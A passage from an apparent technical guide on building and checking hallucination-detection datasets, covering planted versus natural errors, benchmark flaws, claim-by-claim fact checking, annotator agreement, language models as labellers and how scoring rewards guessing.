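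The filter also tends to remove answers that differ from the reference only in a small error. If the reference reads "The FDA approved the vaccine in 2019" and the model writes the same sentence with 2021, the two share nearly every word, so the question never reaches an annotator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRIVIA+ may have too few errors of this kind. They compared detectors' performance at different levels of overlap and found that the AUROC varied by no more than 0.05. But this comparison excludes the commercial model's high-overlap answers, because the filter removed them all.

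Natural errors also go out of date. Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B are old models, so a team that wants to catch a current model's mistakes should collect outputs from that model.

### Planting errors in long texts

The case for planting errors is stronger with longer sources, because someone looking for natural errors has to read the whole source. *LongNovel* (2026), by researchers at East China Normal University, iQIYI and Tencent, is a dataset of summaries of Chinese and English fiction. The source texts run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). The team planted errors to save annotation work and to get an even spread of error types.

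For the Chinese novels, annotators summarized short passages; one person wrote each summary and two revised it. For the English novels, the team used existing human-written summaries. Language models then rewrote summaries to add specific kinds of error: wrong names, numbers or relationships, reversed meanings, altered or invented events, and events in the wrong order or with the wrong cause.

In a faithful summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, for example, Fanny persuades John to give his sisters nothing, and Elinor grows attached to Edward Ferrars. In the altered version, Fanny persuades him to provide for them generously, and Elinor grows attached to Robert Ferrars. The person who requested these changes can locate them without rereading the book.

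GPT-5.2-chat caught 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. The even spread of error types exposed this weakness. A small dataset of natural errors might contain too few order errors to reveal it.

*LongNovel* also has natural errors. Three models wrote summaries, two others scored them for consistency with the source, and another made the final decision. Of the 300 hallucinated summaries in the test set, 156 contain planted errors and the rest natural ones.

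The team argues that training on the planted examples produces better detectors. On the shortest sources, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.577 after training on summaries that models had written freely, and 0.773 after training on the full set with planted errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. On sources of 100,000 tokens, the model's score rose from 0.710 to 0.760.

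This comparison is less convincing because the full training set was nearly three times as large, and about half the errors in the test set came from the same planting method. The gain was also smallest at 100,000 tokens, where planted errors made up the smallest share of the hallucinated summaries (20 of 50). The model may mainly have learned to recognize planted errors, although this pattern could be chance, since there were only 100 summaries at that length. Separate scores for planted and natural errors would help show whether it did.

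The newsroom could use both natural and planted errors. It could take summaries its editors have approved, replace a report's final injury count with the provisional one, and test whether a detector flags the error. To measure how often a model makes such mistakes, the newsroom would still have to check the model's own output.

Planted errors can also be used to test how many errors the people or programs that label natural ones miss. Obeso and colleagues put 904 errors into rephrased Wikipedia passages, and their automatic labelling found 729 of them. They note that errors in text based on Wikipedia are probably easier to check than natural ones.

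### What detectors learn from planted errors

The best evidence on how planted errors affect detectors is a comparison that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, as a detector separately on each dataset. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval but below 0.7 on RAGTruth's questions and TRIVIA+.

F1 exaggerates the gap, because half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers and 35% of those in TRIVIA+. Flagging every answer would score 0.67, 0.31 and 0.52. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out two rates that don't depend on prevalence, the share of hallucinated answers a detector catches and the share of correct answers it wrongly flags:

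| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 99% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 70% caught, 9% wrongly flagged | 77% caught, 30% wrongly flagged |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 87% caught, 24% wrongly flagged | 86% caught, 20% wrongly flagged | 82% caught, 29% wrongly flagged |

The judge, which had no training on any of the datasets, did about as well on RAGTruth's natural errors as on HaluEval's planted ones. Its F1 fell from 0.825 to 0.617 almost entirely because RAGTruth has fewer errors. The fine-tuned detector got worse on both rates. So the planted errors were far easier for a model that had seen thousands of them, but not much easier for one that had to compare each answer with its source, as one would expect if the planted errors share a style.

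A plot of the answers supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues used a small language model to place answers with similar representations close together. HaluEval's planted errors formed a separate group, while the errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the correct answers.

This explanation doesn't fit SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers from a model and checks whether they agree. It wasn't trained on HaluEval or RAGTruth, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it wrongly flagged 12% of HaluEval's correct answers and 73% of RAGTruth's. RAGTruth's answers average well over 100 words, and long answers can easily differ in some detail without being wrong.

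Source length made a large difference within TRIVIA+. These are the F1 scores for three of the six detectors:

| Detector | Source under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |

All six detectors scored lowest on sources over 5,000 characters, or only about two pages. If 35% of the long-source answers are hallucinated, as in the whole dataset, the fine-tuned detector did no better on them than flagging every answer would. Length may not be the only cause, since the long sources probably come from different collections than the short ones, and annotators make more mistakes on long texts. Even so, the newsroom's reports are nearly 40 times as long as the sources on which these detectors began to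 fail.

### Does the benchmark or the detector deserve the score?

In *PARALLAX*, published the same month, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue more broadly that flaws in widely used datasets explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 language models, but ran all the methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

Most of the methods use a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it processes a text. Some of them are probes, small classifiers that predict from these numbers whether the text is hallucinated. To see how far a method could get without any of this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu added a baseline that only compares words:

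score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Here tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight, and cos is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. These are some of the AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 0.98 | Not applicable | 0.77 |
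| DRIFT, a probe that compares several layers | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on one layer | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| PRISM, a probe with a special prompt | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Variation of the activations across ten sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

They conclude that high scores on HaluEval come from answers leaked into the prompt, and that detection is close to chance on RAGTruth, which has no such leak. Both conclusions need qualifying.

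Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that HaluEval and three other datasets put the correct and the false answer into the same prompt. HaluEval does supply answers in pairs, but a developer can show a detector one answer at a time. Chen and colleagues treated each answer as a separate item, and their fine-tuned detector still separated correct from false answers almost perfectly. The leak therefore seems to come from how Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the detectors, while the recognizable style belongs to the dataset. A team can avoid the leak by changing the prompt, but has to replace the examples to remove the style.

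The word-overlap score of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the baseline needs the reference answer, which detectors don't have in normal use. If the correct answers in HaluEval are themselves the reference answers, as the pairing suggests, they match perfectly and a score near 1 is almost guaranteed.

A second run, in which Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, gives better evidence. DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62, but this run both removed the leaked answers and replaced planted errors with natural ones, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

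Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table lists PRISM at 0.39 and the variation method at 0.78. They used 500 responses and held out 100 for testing. With a test set that small, a useless method would rarely score more than about 0.12 away from 0.5 by chance. The 0.78 is therefore either a real signal or a mistake in the table, and the experiment is worth repeating.

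The choice of model matters more. RAGTruth's responses come from two GPT models, three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, but the RAGTruth tests used only Llama-3.3-70B. The probes therefore used one model's activations as it processed text by other models. If Llama-2 had some internal sign of uncertainty when it made up a date, these probes had no access to it. The low scores are evidence against probing a different model from the one that generated the text, but they don't show whether probing the original model would work.

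Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP, a detector of this general kind, on Llama-2-7B, and it reached an F1 of 0.630 on RAGTruth. That doesn't settle the question either, because they may have scored it only on Llama-2-7B's own answers. More than half of those contain a hallucination, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.68.

Some of the wrong answers in HaluBench may be planted, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its answers as freely generated. Word overlap scored 0.77 on it, while they expect about 0.5 for freely generated text. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, while one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307, worse than guessing, which suggests that HaluBench is more like HaluEval than RAGTruth. Readers would need to know how each wrong answer was produced before relying on the probes' score of 0.91 on HaluBench, their best result.

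### Why comparing the texts works better on RAGTruth

Detectors that compare an answer with its source do much better on RAGTruth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates as a judge correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83 on the question-answering part. This is only roughly comparable with the probes' results, because the judge is a different model and Hussain and Kantarcioglu also included news. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 0.55 when asked to assess the answers, so a text-based detector also needs a capable model or a good prompt.

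The main reason is probably that RAGTruth's labels describe how an answer relates to its source. A detector can find the wrong weeks in the ultrasound answer by comparing it with the source, no matter which model wrote the answer or how confident that model was.

Confidence may even be misleading here. A model can add the correct sentence about Ervebo from memory with high confidence, and RAGTruth's annotators would still mark it. A probe that looks for signs of falsehood or doubt would miss that sentence.

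DRIFT also averages the activations over the whole response. One wrong date in a 150-word answer hardly changes that average.

### Checks to run before labelling

A team can find many of these flaws before paying for careful labels. Planted errors already have labels, and for natural errors, quickly labeling a pilot batch of about 200 outputs is enough to reveal the worst problems.

A word-overlap baseline that uses only the inputs available to the detector is the first thing to try. For a summary, this could be the share of its words that don't appear in the source. A fairly good score is acceptable, since an invented name is a word the source lacks. But if overlap alone reaches an AUROC of 0.9, the dataset leaves little room to show that a detector does more than measure overlap. It then needs errors that reuse words from the source, such as a provisional figure in place of the final one.

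The team should also train a simple classifier on the answers alone, with the question and source removed. Whether a sentence is supported depends on the source, so this classifier should do little better than guessing. If it scores 0.9, the wrong answers differ in style from the correct ones, and a detector trained on the dataset will probably learn that difference.

Natural errors can fail this check too, because some models make far more of them than others. On RAGTruth's questions, Llama-2-7B-chat hallucinated more than ten times as often as GPT-4. A classifier that only identified which model wrote each answer, and flagged all of Llama's, would reach an AUROC of 0.79 on the two models' combined answers. Scoring a detector separately on each model's answers removes this advantage.

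Length can also reveal the label. A quick test is to rank the answers by word count and calculate the AUROC. If planted errors are longer than the correct answers, the team can have the model rewrite them to the same length. With natural errors, length and hallucination may be truly related, since a longer answer has more claims that could be wrong. It makes sense to keep those answers and add a subset in which hallucinated and correct answers have similar lengths. A detector that does well on the full set but badly on the subset was probably relying on length.

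Finally, no source should appear in more than one split. This is easy to get wrong when one source produces many examples. *LongNovel* cuts each book into overlapping stretches, so neighbouring examples share about half their text, and the splits must be made by book to keep them apart. But its list of Chinese novels includes *I'm Waiting for You in the Memory* under both training and validation. The team used the validation set to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the overlap could have affected that choice.

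Prompts without a source document can also overlap. Obeso and colleagues removed their 2,000 test prompts from the training pool, but LongFact++ has 20 questions on each narrow topic. Unless they also split by topic, a detector could be trained on one question about herpesvirus DNA and tested on another. The interim and final reports of one inquiry would cause the same problem for the newsroom, so they belong in the same split.

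## Labelling the errors and checking the labels

Once a team has outputs worth keeping, annotators have to mark what is wrong in them, and the team has to decide how much text each label covers. This short biography contains two errors:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and won a second one, also in Physics, in 1911. He died in a road accident in 1908, and she remained an inspiration to everyone who met her.

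Her second prize was in Chemistry, and Pierre Curie died in 1906. The paragraph's hallucination rate depends on the unit:

| Unit | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Claim | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Word, from marked spans | 2 of 47 ("Physics" and "1908") | 4% |

(The seven claims leave out the remark about inspiration, which nobody could check.)

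Real datasets show the same spread. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span, as 29.6% of 5,767 answers do. In the test portion, about 18% of the answers have a marked span, but the spans cover 4% of the words.

A team can always turn fine labels into coarse ones, since a marked span also shows which sentence and which response are wrong. Turning coarse labels into fine ones takes guesswork. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a word-level detector, uses one dataset that has only sentence labels, and treats every word of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. On the last sentence about the Curies, a detector that flagged exactly "1908" would then be scored as finding only 1 of 18 supposedly wrong words.

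Annotators agree less on fine-grained labels, though. Two people labelled each RAGTruth response, and Niu and colleagues report that they agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Some of that gap must come from disagreement over where a span starts and ends, because one annotator may mark "Physics" and another "also in Physics". Detectors also have trouble with boundaries. Huang and Lane report that when GPT-5-mini found a marked error but flagged too much text, its span was 23 words too long on average. Scoring it by sentence instead of by word raises its average F1 from 0.498 to 0.691.

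Sentence labels are enough for an editor who will reread the whole sentence anyway, and span labels are worth the extra work mainly for training. Response labels suit short answers, but on long ones they stop distinguishing good models from bad, because good models' long answers often contain an error too. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 63% of texts with 100 claims contain at least one error.

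### Checking a text claim by claim

Long factual answers are hard to label by sentence because one sentence often mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies, which averaged 4.4 facts per sentence. They therefore split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports:

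FActScore = supported claims / all claims, averaged over the biographies the model writes

SAFE, the checking program that Google DeepMind released with LongFact in 2024, searches Google instead. It also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Here is the method applied to the Curie paragraph:

| Claim after splitting | Claim rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
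| She was born in Warsaw | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Born in Warsaw | Supported |
| She was born in 1867 | Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Born on 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| She shared the 1903 prize with her husband | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie | Both were among that year's winners | Supported |
| She won a second one in 1911 | Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911 | She won in 1911 | Supported |
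| It was in Physics | Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was in Physics | The 1911 prize was in Chemistry | Not supported |
| He died in a road accident | Pierre Curie died in a road accident | A horse-drawn wagon ran him over | Supported |
| He died in 1908 | Pierre Curie died in 1908 | He died in April 1906 | Not supported |

The score is 5/7, or 71%. Without the rewriting, a search for "He died in 1908" could return almost any man's obituary.

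Min and colleagues first did this by hand. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of claims for each biography, and freelancers corrected it. Other freelancers looked up each claim in Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A second person labelled a tenth of the data and agreed with the first on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model had written the biography. A biography had between 26 and 41 claims on average, and labelling one cost about $4.

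SAFE was meant to replace human labelling. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE's verdicts matched those of human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. BTW Media's *Google's DeepMind unveils a superhuman AI system SAFE* reports that SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. It also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suggested that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker and asked for a comparison with expert fact-checkers.

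The figures support Marcus's objection. If the sample is typical, the human raters SAFE beat were right on at most 24% of the facts in dispute. Their overall accuracy was therefore at most 72% + 0.24 × 28%, or about 79%, which means they were wrong on at least one fact in five.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, made a better comparison. Three annotators with full access to the web labelled 786 claims from biographies, and the majority decided. The researchers then ran FActScore's program, SAFE and their own method, BAFE, on the same claims:

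| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE looks for a Wikipedia page first and sends one Google query only if the page does not support the claim. SAFE searches five times for every claim by default. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the results were duplicates, and they suspect that search snippets also mislead the model because the snippets lack context.

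Agreement rates like these need a baseline, because most claims in a good biography are true. BAFE rates between 90% and 95% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies as supported. A program that marked every claim as supported would do about as well as BAFE on text like that. A team considering one of these programs should therefore check what share of the false claims it catches.

### Where claim checking goes wrong

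Mistakes can occur as soon as a model splits the text into claims. If it leaves "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" in one piece, a checker may find the 1911 prize and accept the whole statement, even though that prize was in Chemistry. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among the recurring causes of wrong verdicts. *MedScore* (2025) points out that splitting text too finely also distorts the score, because repeated claims count several times. Adding "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" to the list of claims would raise the paragraph's score from 71% to 78% with no change to the text.

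An extracted claim can also lose the context that made it true. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of John Smith, who talks about government regulations in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. If the claim leaves out the podcast and the vehicles, a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false. People who read only the claim probably wouldn't notice the omission. The paper therefore recommends testing whether the missing context changes the checker's verdict.

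Models also lose points for opinions, examples and hypothetical cases, because a checker finds no support for them even though they aren't false. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns about this. To address it, the splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) first selects statements that an outside fact-checker could in theory verify, then breaks them up.

With current models, splitting text into claims may no longer be the main problem. *VetScore* (2026), which covers long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of the claim lists for 120 passages. Eleven lists had a flaw, most often a slight change of meaning, and none had an invented or missing claim. Correcting the flawed lists changed the scores of those passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

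Finding the right evidence seems to matter more. FActScore's low agreement in the table comes mainly from relying on a single Wikipedia page per person. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. That is true, but it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

Human annotators also make this mistake. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies by PerplexityAI, a system with web search. Three of the labels were wrong, typically because the annotator had checked only the subject's own page. Another claim was marked unsupported because Wikipedia was inconsistent about a film award, and five were opinions, which the system had often copied from Wikipedia.

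The worst option is to let a model check claims from memory. When ChatGPT did so in 2023, it accepted 82.1% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, while human annotators had accepted 42.5%. When it was given Wikipedia passages, it accepted 47.6%. Newer models have more knowledge, but supplying evidence still helps. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims.

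Min and colleagues also found that a program can estimate the average score accurately while misjudging many individual claims. Their closest estimate for ChatGPT's biographies was 58.7%, against 58.3% from human labels, because the program's false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancelled out. Another program judged individual claims more accurately, but its average was further off because most of its mistakes were false acceptances. The first program is suitable for ranking models, but the second is better for labelling a validation set, where each label has to be right.

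### How Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+

For answers based on a supplied source, annotators have their evidence in front of them, but they may have to read a lot of it. Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds, audited their work and corrected systematic mistakes. The annotators highlighted the relevant words in the source and labelled each sentence of the answer as supported, supplementary, contradicted or not mentioned. (A supplementary sentence, such as "This answer is based on the article", counts as faithful.)

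Most of the written guideline deals with borderline cases:

- An answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The article quotes Docter but never gives his title, so the label is "not mentioned", even though the title is correct.
- An answer gives a share price for 8 August. The article gives the same price for "today" but has a timestamp of 1 August, so the label is "contradicted".
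- The source itself is wrong about something well known, and the answer repeats it. The label is "supported".
- Annotators may look up general terms on the internet, but not specific events, dates or people.

Two annotators labelled each sentence in about a third of the data. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two voted. Chen and colleagues then removed several weak annotators and had three people label each remaining item.

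They identified the weak annotators with the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method from 1979 that estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers. It starts by taking the majority vote on each item as the provisional truth. It then counts how often each annotator gives each label when the provisional truth is "faithful" and when it is "unfaithful". With these error rates it recalculates the truth, giving more weight to reliable annotators:

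P(true label is k, given the votes) ∝ share of items with label k × product over annotators of P(that annotator's vote, if the truth is k)

The new truths give new error rates, and the procedure repeats until nothing changes much.

Suppose 35% of items are unfaithful, and three annotators are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time on both kinds of item. The best annotator votes "unfaithful" and the other two vote "faithful". The odds that the item is unfaithful are then

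(0.35/0.65) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.38

or a probability of 58%, so the model overrules the majority. Chen and colleagues used it only to choose annotators and kept majority voting for the labels.

A response takes the most severe label given to any of its sentences. In one three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg, the source supports the first and third sentences, but the second adds that the battle caused over 50,000 casualties, a number the source does not give. The whole answer is therefore labelled unfaithful.

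This rule matches how a reader would judge a short answer, but it magnifies false alarms in long ones. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of sound sentences, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless answer has a 14% chance of being wrongly labelled if it has three sentences and a 40% chance if it has ten. Chen and colleagues also planned to release the sentence labels, which would let others combine them differently.

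### What extra votes add

After training, a single TRIVIA+ annotator was right about 77% of the time. If annotators make mistakes independently and there are only two possible labels, the majority of three is right with probability

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.866

and two annotators who agree are right with probability

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.918

With four possible labels, the second figure should be even higher, because two people who are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. Chen and colleagues observed 89%.

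The shortfall suggests that annotators tend to err on the same hard items. For example, five hurried readers may all miss a correction in a footnote to a long source. In the two-label case, an accuracy of 89% for agreeing pairs implies that both annotators are wrong on 7.6% of items, compared with 5.3% if their errors were independent. The difference is modest and could partly be noise, but it means that a third or fifth vote adds less than the formula predicts.

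Dawid-Skene has the same weakness, since it also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If four people overlook the footnote and one finds it, the method treats the majority as probably right and lowers its estimate of the careful reader's accuracy.

Agreement in the second round was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 on single claims about people. The tasks differ, but a short claim that stands alone is probably easier to judge than a sentence that depends on several pages of source text.

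### Language models as labellers

Paying for six votes per sentence is expensive, so many teams ask a language model for the labels. Chen and colleagues tested this with a large commercial model, whose labels for TRIVIA+ responses matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. That is close to the 77% of a single annotator, although the two figures are only roughly comparable. (Labelling every response as faithful would have matched about 65%.)

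A model is still a worse labeller than this makes it look, because its mistakes are systematic. Chen and colleagues scored five detectors against the human labels and against four sets of faulty ones. The model wrote one set. For two others, they replaced 15% of the human labels with votes that had disagreed with the final label, taking them either from a few chosen annotators or at random from all of them. For the last set, they flipped 15% of the labels at random. These are the F1 scores, except for a judge with a plain prompt, which has no score against the model's labels:

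| Detector | Human labels | Model's labels | Dissenting annotators | Random dissenting votes | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.644 | 0.611 |
| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.636 | 0.613 |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.612 | 0.620 |

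Random labelling mistakes lower every detector's score by a similar amount, so they barely change which detector a team would choose. The model's labels do change the ranking. SelfCheckGPT and the judge with the optimized prompt score almost the same on human labels, but the judge leads by 15 points on the model's labels because it makes the same mistakes. A team that relied on those labels would think the judge was nearly perfect.

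Label errors matter less in training. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.663 after training on clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 after training on the four faulty sets, including the one labelled by the model. With 645 test answers, chance could produce a drop of two or three points, although all four faulty sets lowered the score. The judge given three examples lost less than a point.

It therefore makes sense to train on a model's labels and save human annotators for the validation and test sets. *LEMON* (2026) follows the first half of this advice. It extends RAGTruth with answers from three newer models and uses Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, to mark the errors. A manual check of a sample found that most flagged spans were real errors and that Qwen over-flagged more often than it missed errors. *LEMON* reasonably calls the labels accurate enough to train on, but a detector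 tuned on them may also over-flag.

### Errors that human annotators missed or imagined

Human labels need checking as well. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined set, RAGTruth-Enhance. The two differ on 1,546 responses, and the original annotators had marked no hallucinations in 676 of these. RAGTruth has 17,790 responses, so at least 3.8% of those in the refined set changed from clean to hallucinated.

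The refined set adds 3,540 spans. The largest group (39%) is generalizations that go further than the source. A quarter of the spans are mistakes in numbers or logic. In one case, the source says that an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), and the response gets the arithmetic slightly wrong. Inferences stated as fact make up 18%, and another 8% bring in outside knowledge.

These last two groups are also where careful readers disagree. If a source describes one route into a country and a response calls it a "common route", some annotators will see a fabrication and others a loose paraphrase. Stricter labels change the standard as well as correct errors, so a detector's score on RAGTruth-Enhance is not comparable with its score on the original.

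Huang and Lane's results suggest, by contrast, that annotators mark too much. GPT-5.4 classed 64% of the spans that their GPT-5-mini detector missed as labelling errors. If those unchecked verdicts are right, about 1,600 of the 10,066 marked spans (16%) are questionable.

Their definition of a labelling error is broad, however, and includes acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences, duplicates and sentence fragments as well as spans that the source supports. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as the detector, GPT-5-mini, so the two may miss the same errors. If both treat a certain kind of inference as harmless, GPT-5.4 will class the annotator's label as an error whenever GPT-5-mini fails to flag one. The 64% is a good reason to inspect the labels, but it doesn't justify deleting them.

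An easy way to test such a figure is to mix 100 of the disputed spans with 100 that the detector and the annotators both marked, and have two people judge all 200 without knowing which is which. If they reject far more of the disputed spans, the labels probably do have the problem GPT-5.4 reported.

Huang and Lane believe that faulty annotations do not affect the ranking of detectors. This may be true when the mistakes are random, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It is less likely to be true when annotators consistently make the same mistake, such as marking every inference as an error, because this favours detectors trained on labels with the same mistake.

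### Labels from a world with known facts

A team can avoid annotation altogether by inventing the world that the questions are about. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with small grid-based games, chess positions and command-line sessions. In the grid games, the program stores the position of every object and door, so it can compute the right answer to each question.

A model might read a description of several rooms and then answer questions about how many keys it saw, whether a door was open, or what a fire would destroy next. A notice board may contradict what the model has observed, in which case the observation takes priority. Some questions can't be answered from the available information, and the correct reply is "can't determine". A short program checks each reply against the stored facts, without any human or model judge.

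This approach has large advantages over annotation. The labels for the grid games and chess are as reliable as the code, and researchers can easily make new levels that a model cannot have memorized. They can also change one thing at a time. GPT-5.4-mini gave false answers to 15.4% of questions when it received the grid as a list of objects, and to 29.0% when it received a drawing made of text characters. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible, but on 25.3% of those about causes and consequences.

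The errors are also natural, because nobody tells the model to make them. But the answers are mostly yes or no, numbers, or coordinates, so the method is little help with overstated generalizations or misleading paraphrases in prose. Many people would also call a wrong prediction about a spreading fire a reasoning mistake rather than a hallucination.

The command-line part is more realistic, but its answers are less certain. GPT-5.4 wrote its 529 questions and their answers from records of real sessions and the changes those sessions made to files. Liu and colleagues kept only the questions with the top score for being answerable. Scoring is still rule-based, but the answer key is partly a model's work, and a mistake in it would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

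A newsroom could use the same idea to test model-written summaries. It would draw up a table of facts for an invented inquiry, with a provisional injury count, a final count and a breakdown by site. A program would place these facts in different chapters of a long report, and a simple script could then check whether the figures in a model's summary match the table. This would isolate one kind of mistake with little effort, but an invented report will be tidier than a real one, and editors would still have to read summaries of real reports to find other kinds of mistake.

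### A labelling procedure

The newsroom from the earlier example has 60 summaries to label, two for each of 30 reports. A careful process would look like this:

1. **Run a pilot.** Two editors each label the same six summaries, sentence by sentence, and copy out the passage of the report that supports or contradicts each sentence. They will disagree often, and the disagreements are the main product of this stage. The pilot reports should not be among the 30.

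2. **Write the guideline.** For every disagreement in the pilot, the editors add a rule and an example, as Chen and colleagues did for share prices and job titles. The newsroom's guideline would have to cover rounded figures, provisional figures, and whether "the inquiry criticized the council" is a fair summary of three mild paragraphs. If the rules change later, the editors have to revisit the summaries they have already labelled.

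3. **Label everything twice.** The editors work separately and do not know which model wrote which summary. Two labels also give a rough estimate of what both editors missed. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 are the same, they have found 47 between them, and the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. The true number is probably higher, because both will tend to overlook the same subtle errors. Double labelling would take about 120 hours at the earlier estimate of an hour per summary, so a newsroom with less time could label a third of the summaries twice to measure agreement, and accept more doubt about the rest.

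4. **Settle the disagreements.** A third editor looks at each disputed sentence together with the passages the others copied out, and records the reason for the decision. Taking a majority vote would be quicker, but one editor who has found a correction on page 61 should outweigh two who have not. The dataset should keep the original labels alongside the final ones, since they show which sentences are hard.

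5. **Audit the result.** A model judge checks the finished labels against the reports, and an editor reviews every case where it disagrees. The editor should also review a random sample of cases where the judge and the labels agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would gradually move the labels toward the judge's opinions. The judge should come from a different company than any detector the newsroom plans to test, and have a different prompt, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes. Planting a dozen known errors in copies of the summaries shows how many the judge would miss.

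## Scoring wrong answers, refusals and omissions

To turn labels into a score, a team has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, a refusal and a missing fact. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines to answer 10. Model B gets 59 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer 36. A benchmark that counts only right answers ranks Model A first, although it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Model B.

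### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this way of scoring is a large part of why hallucination persists. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Some errors of this kind arise when a model first learns from a large body of text. The birthdays of little-known people follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model fitted closely to its training text generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if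 the text contains no mistakes.

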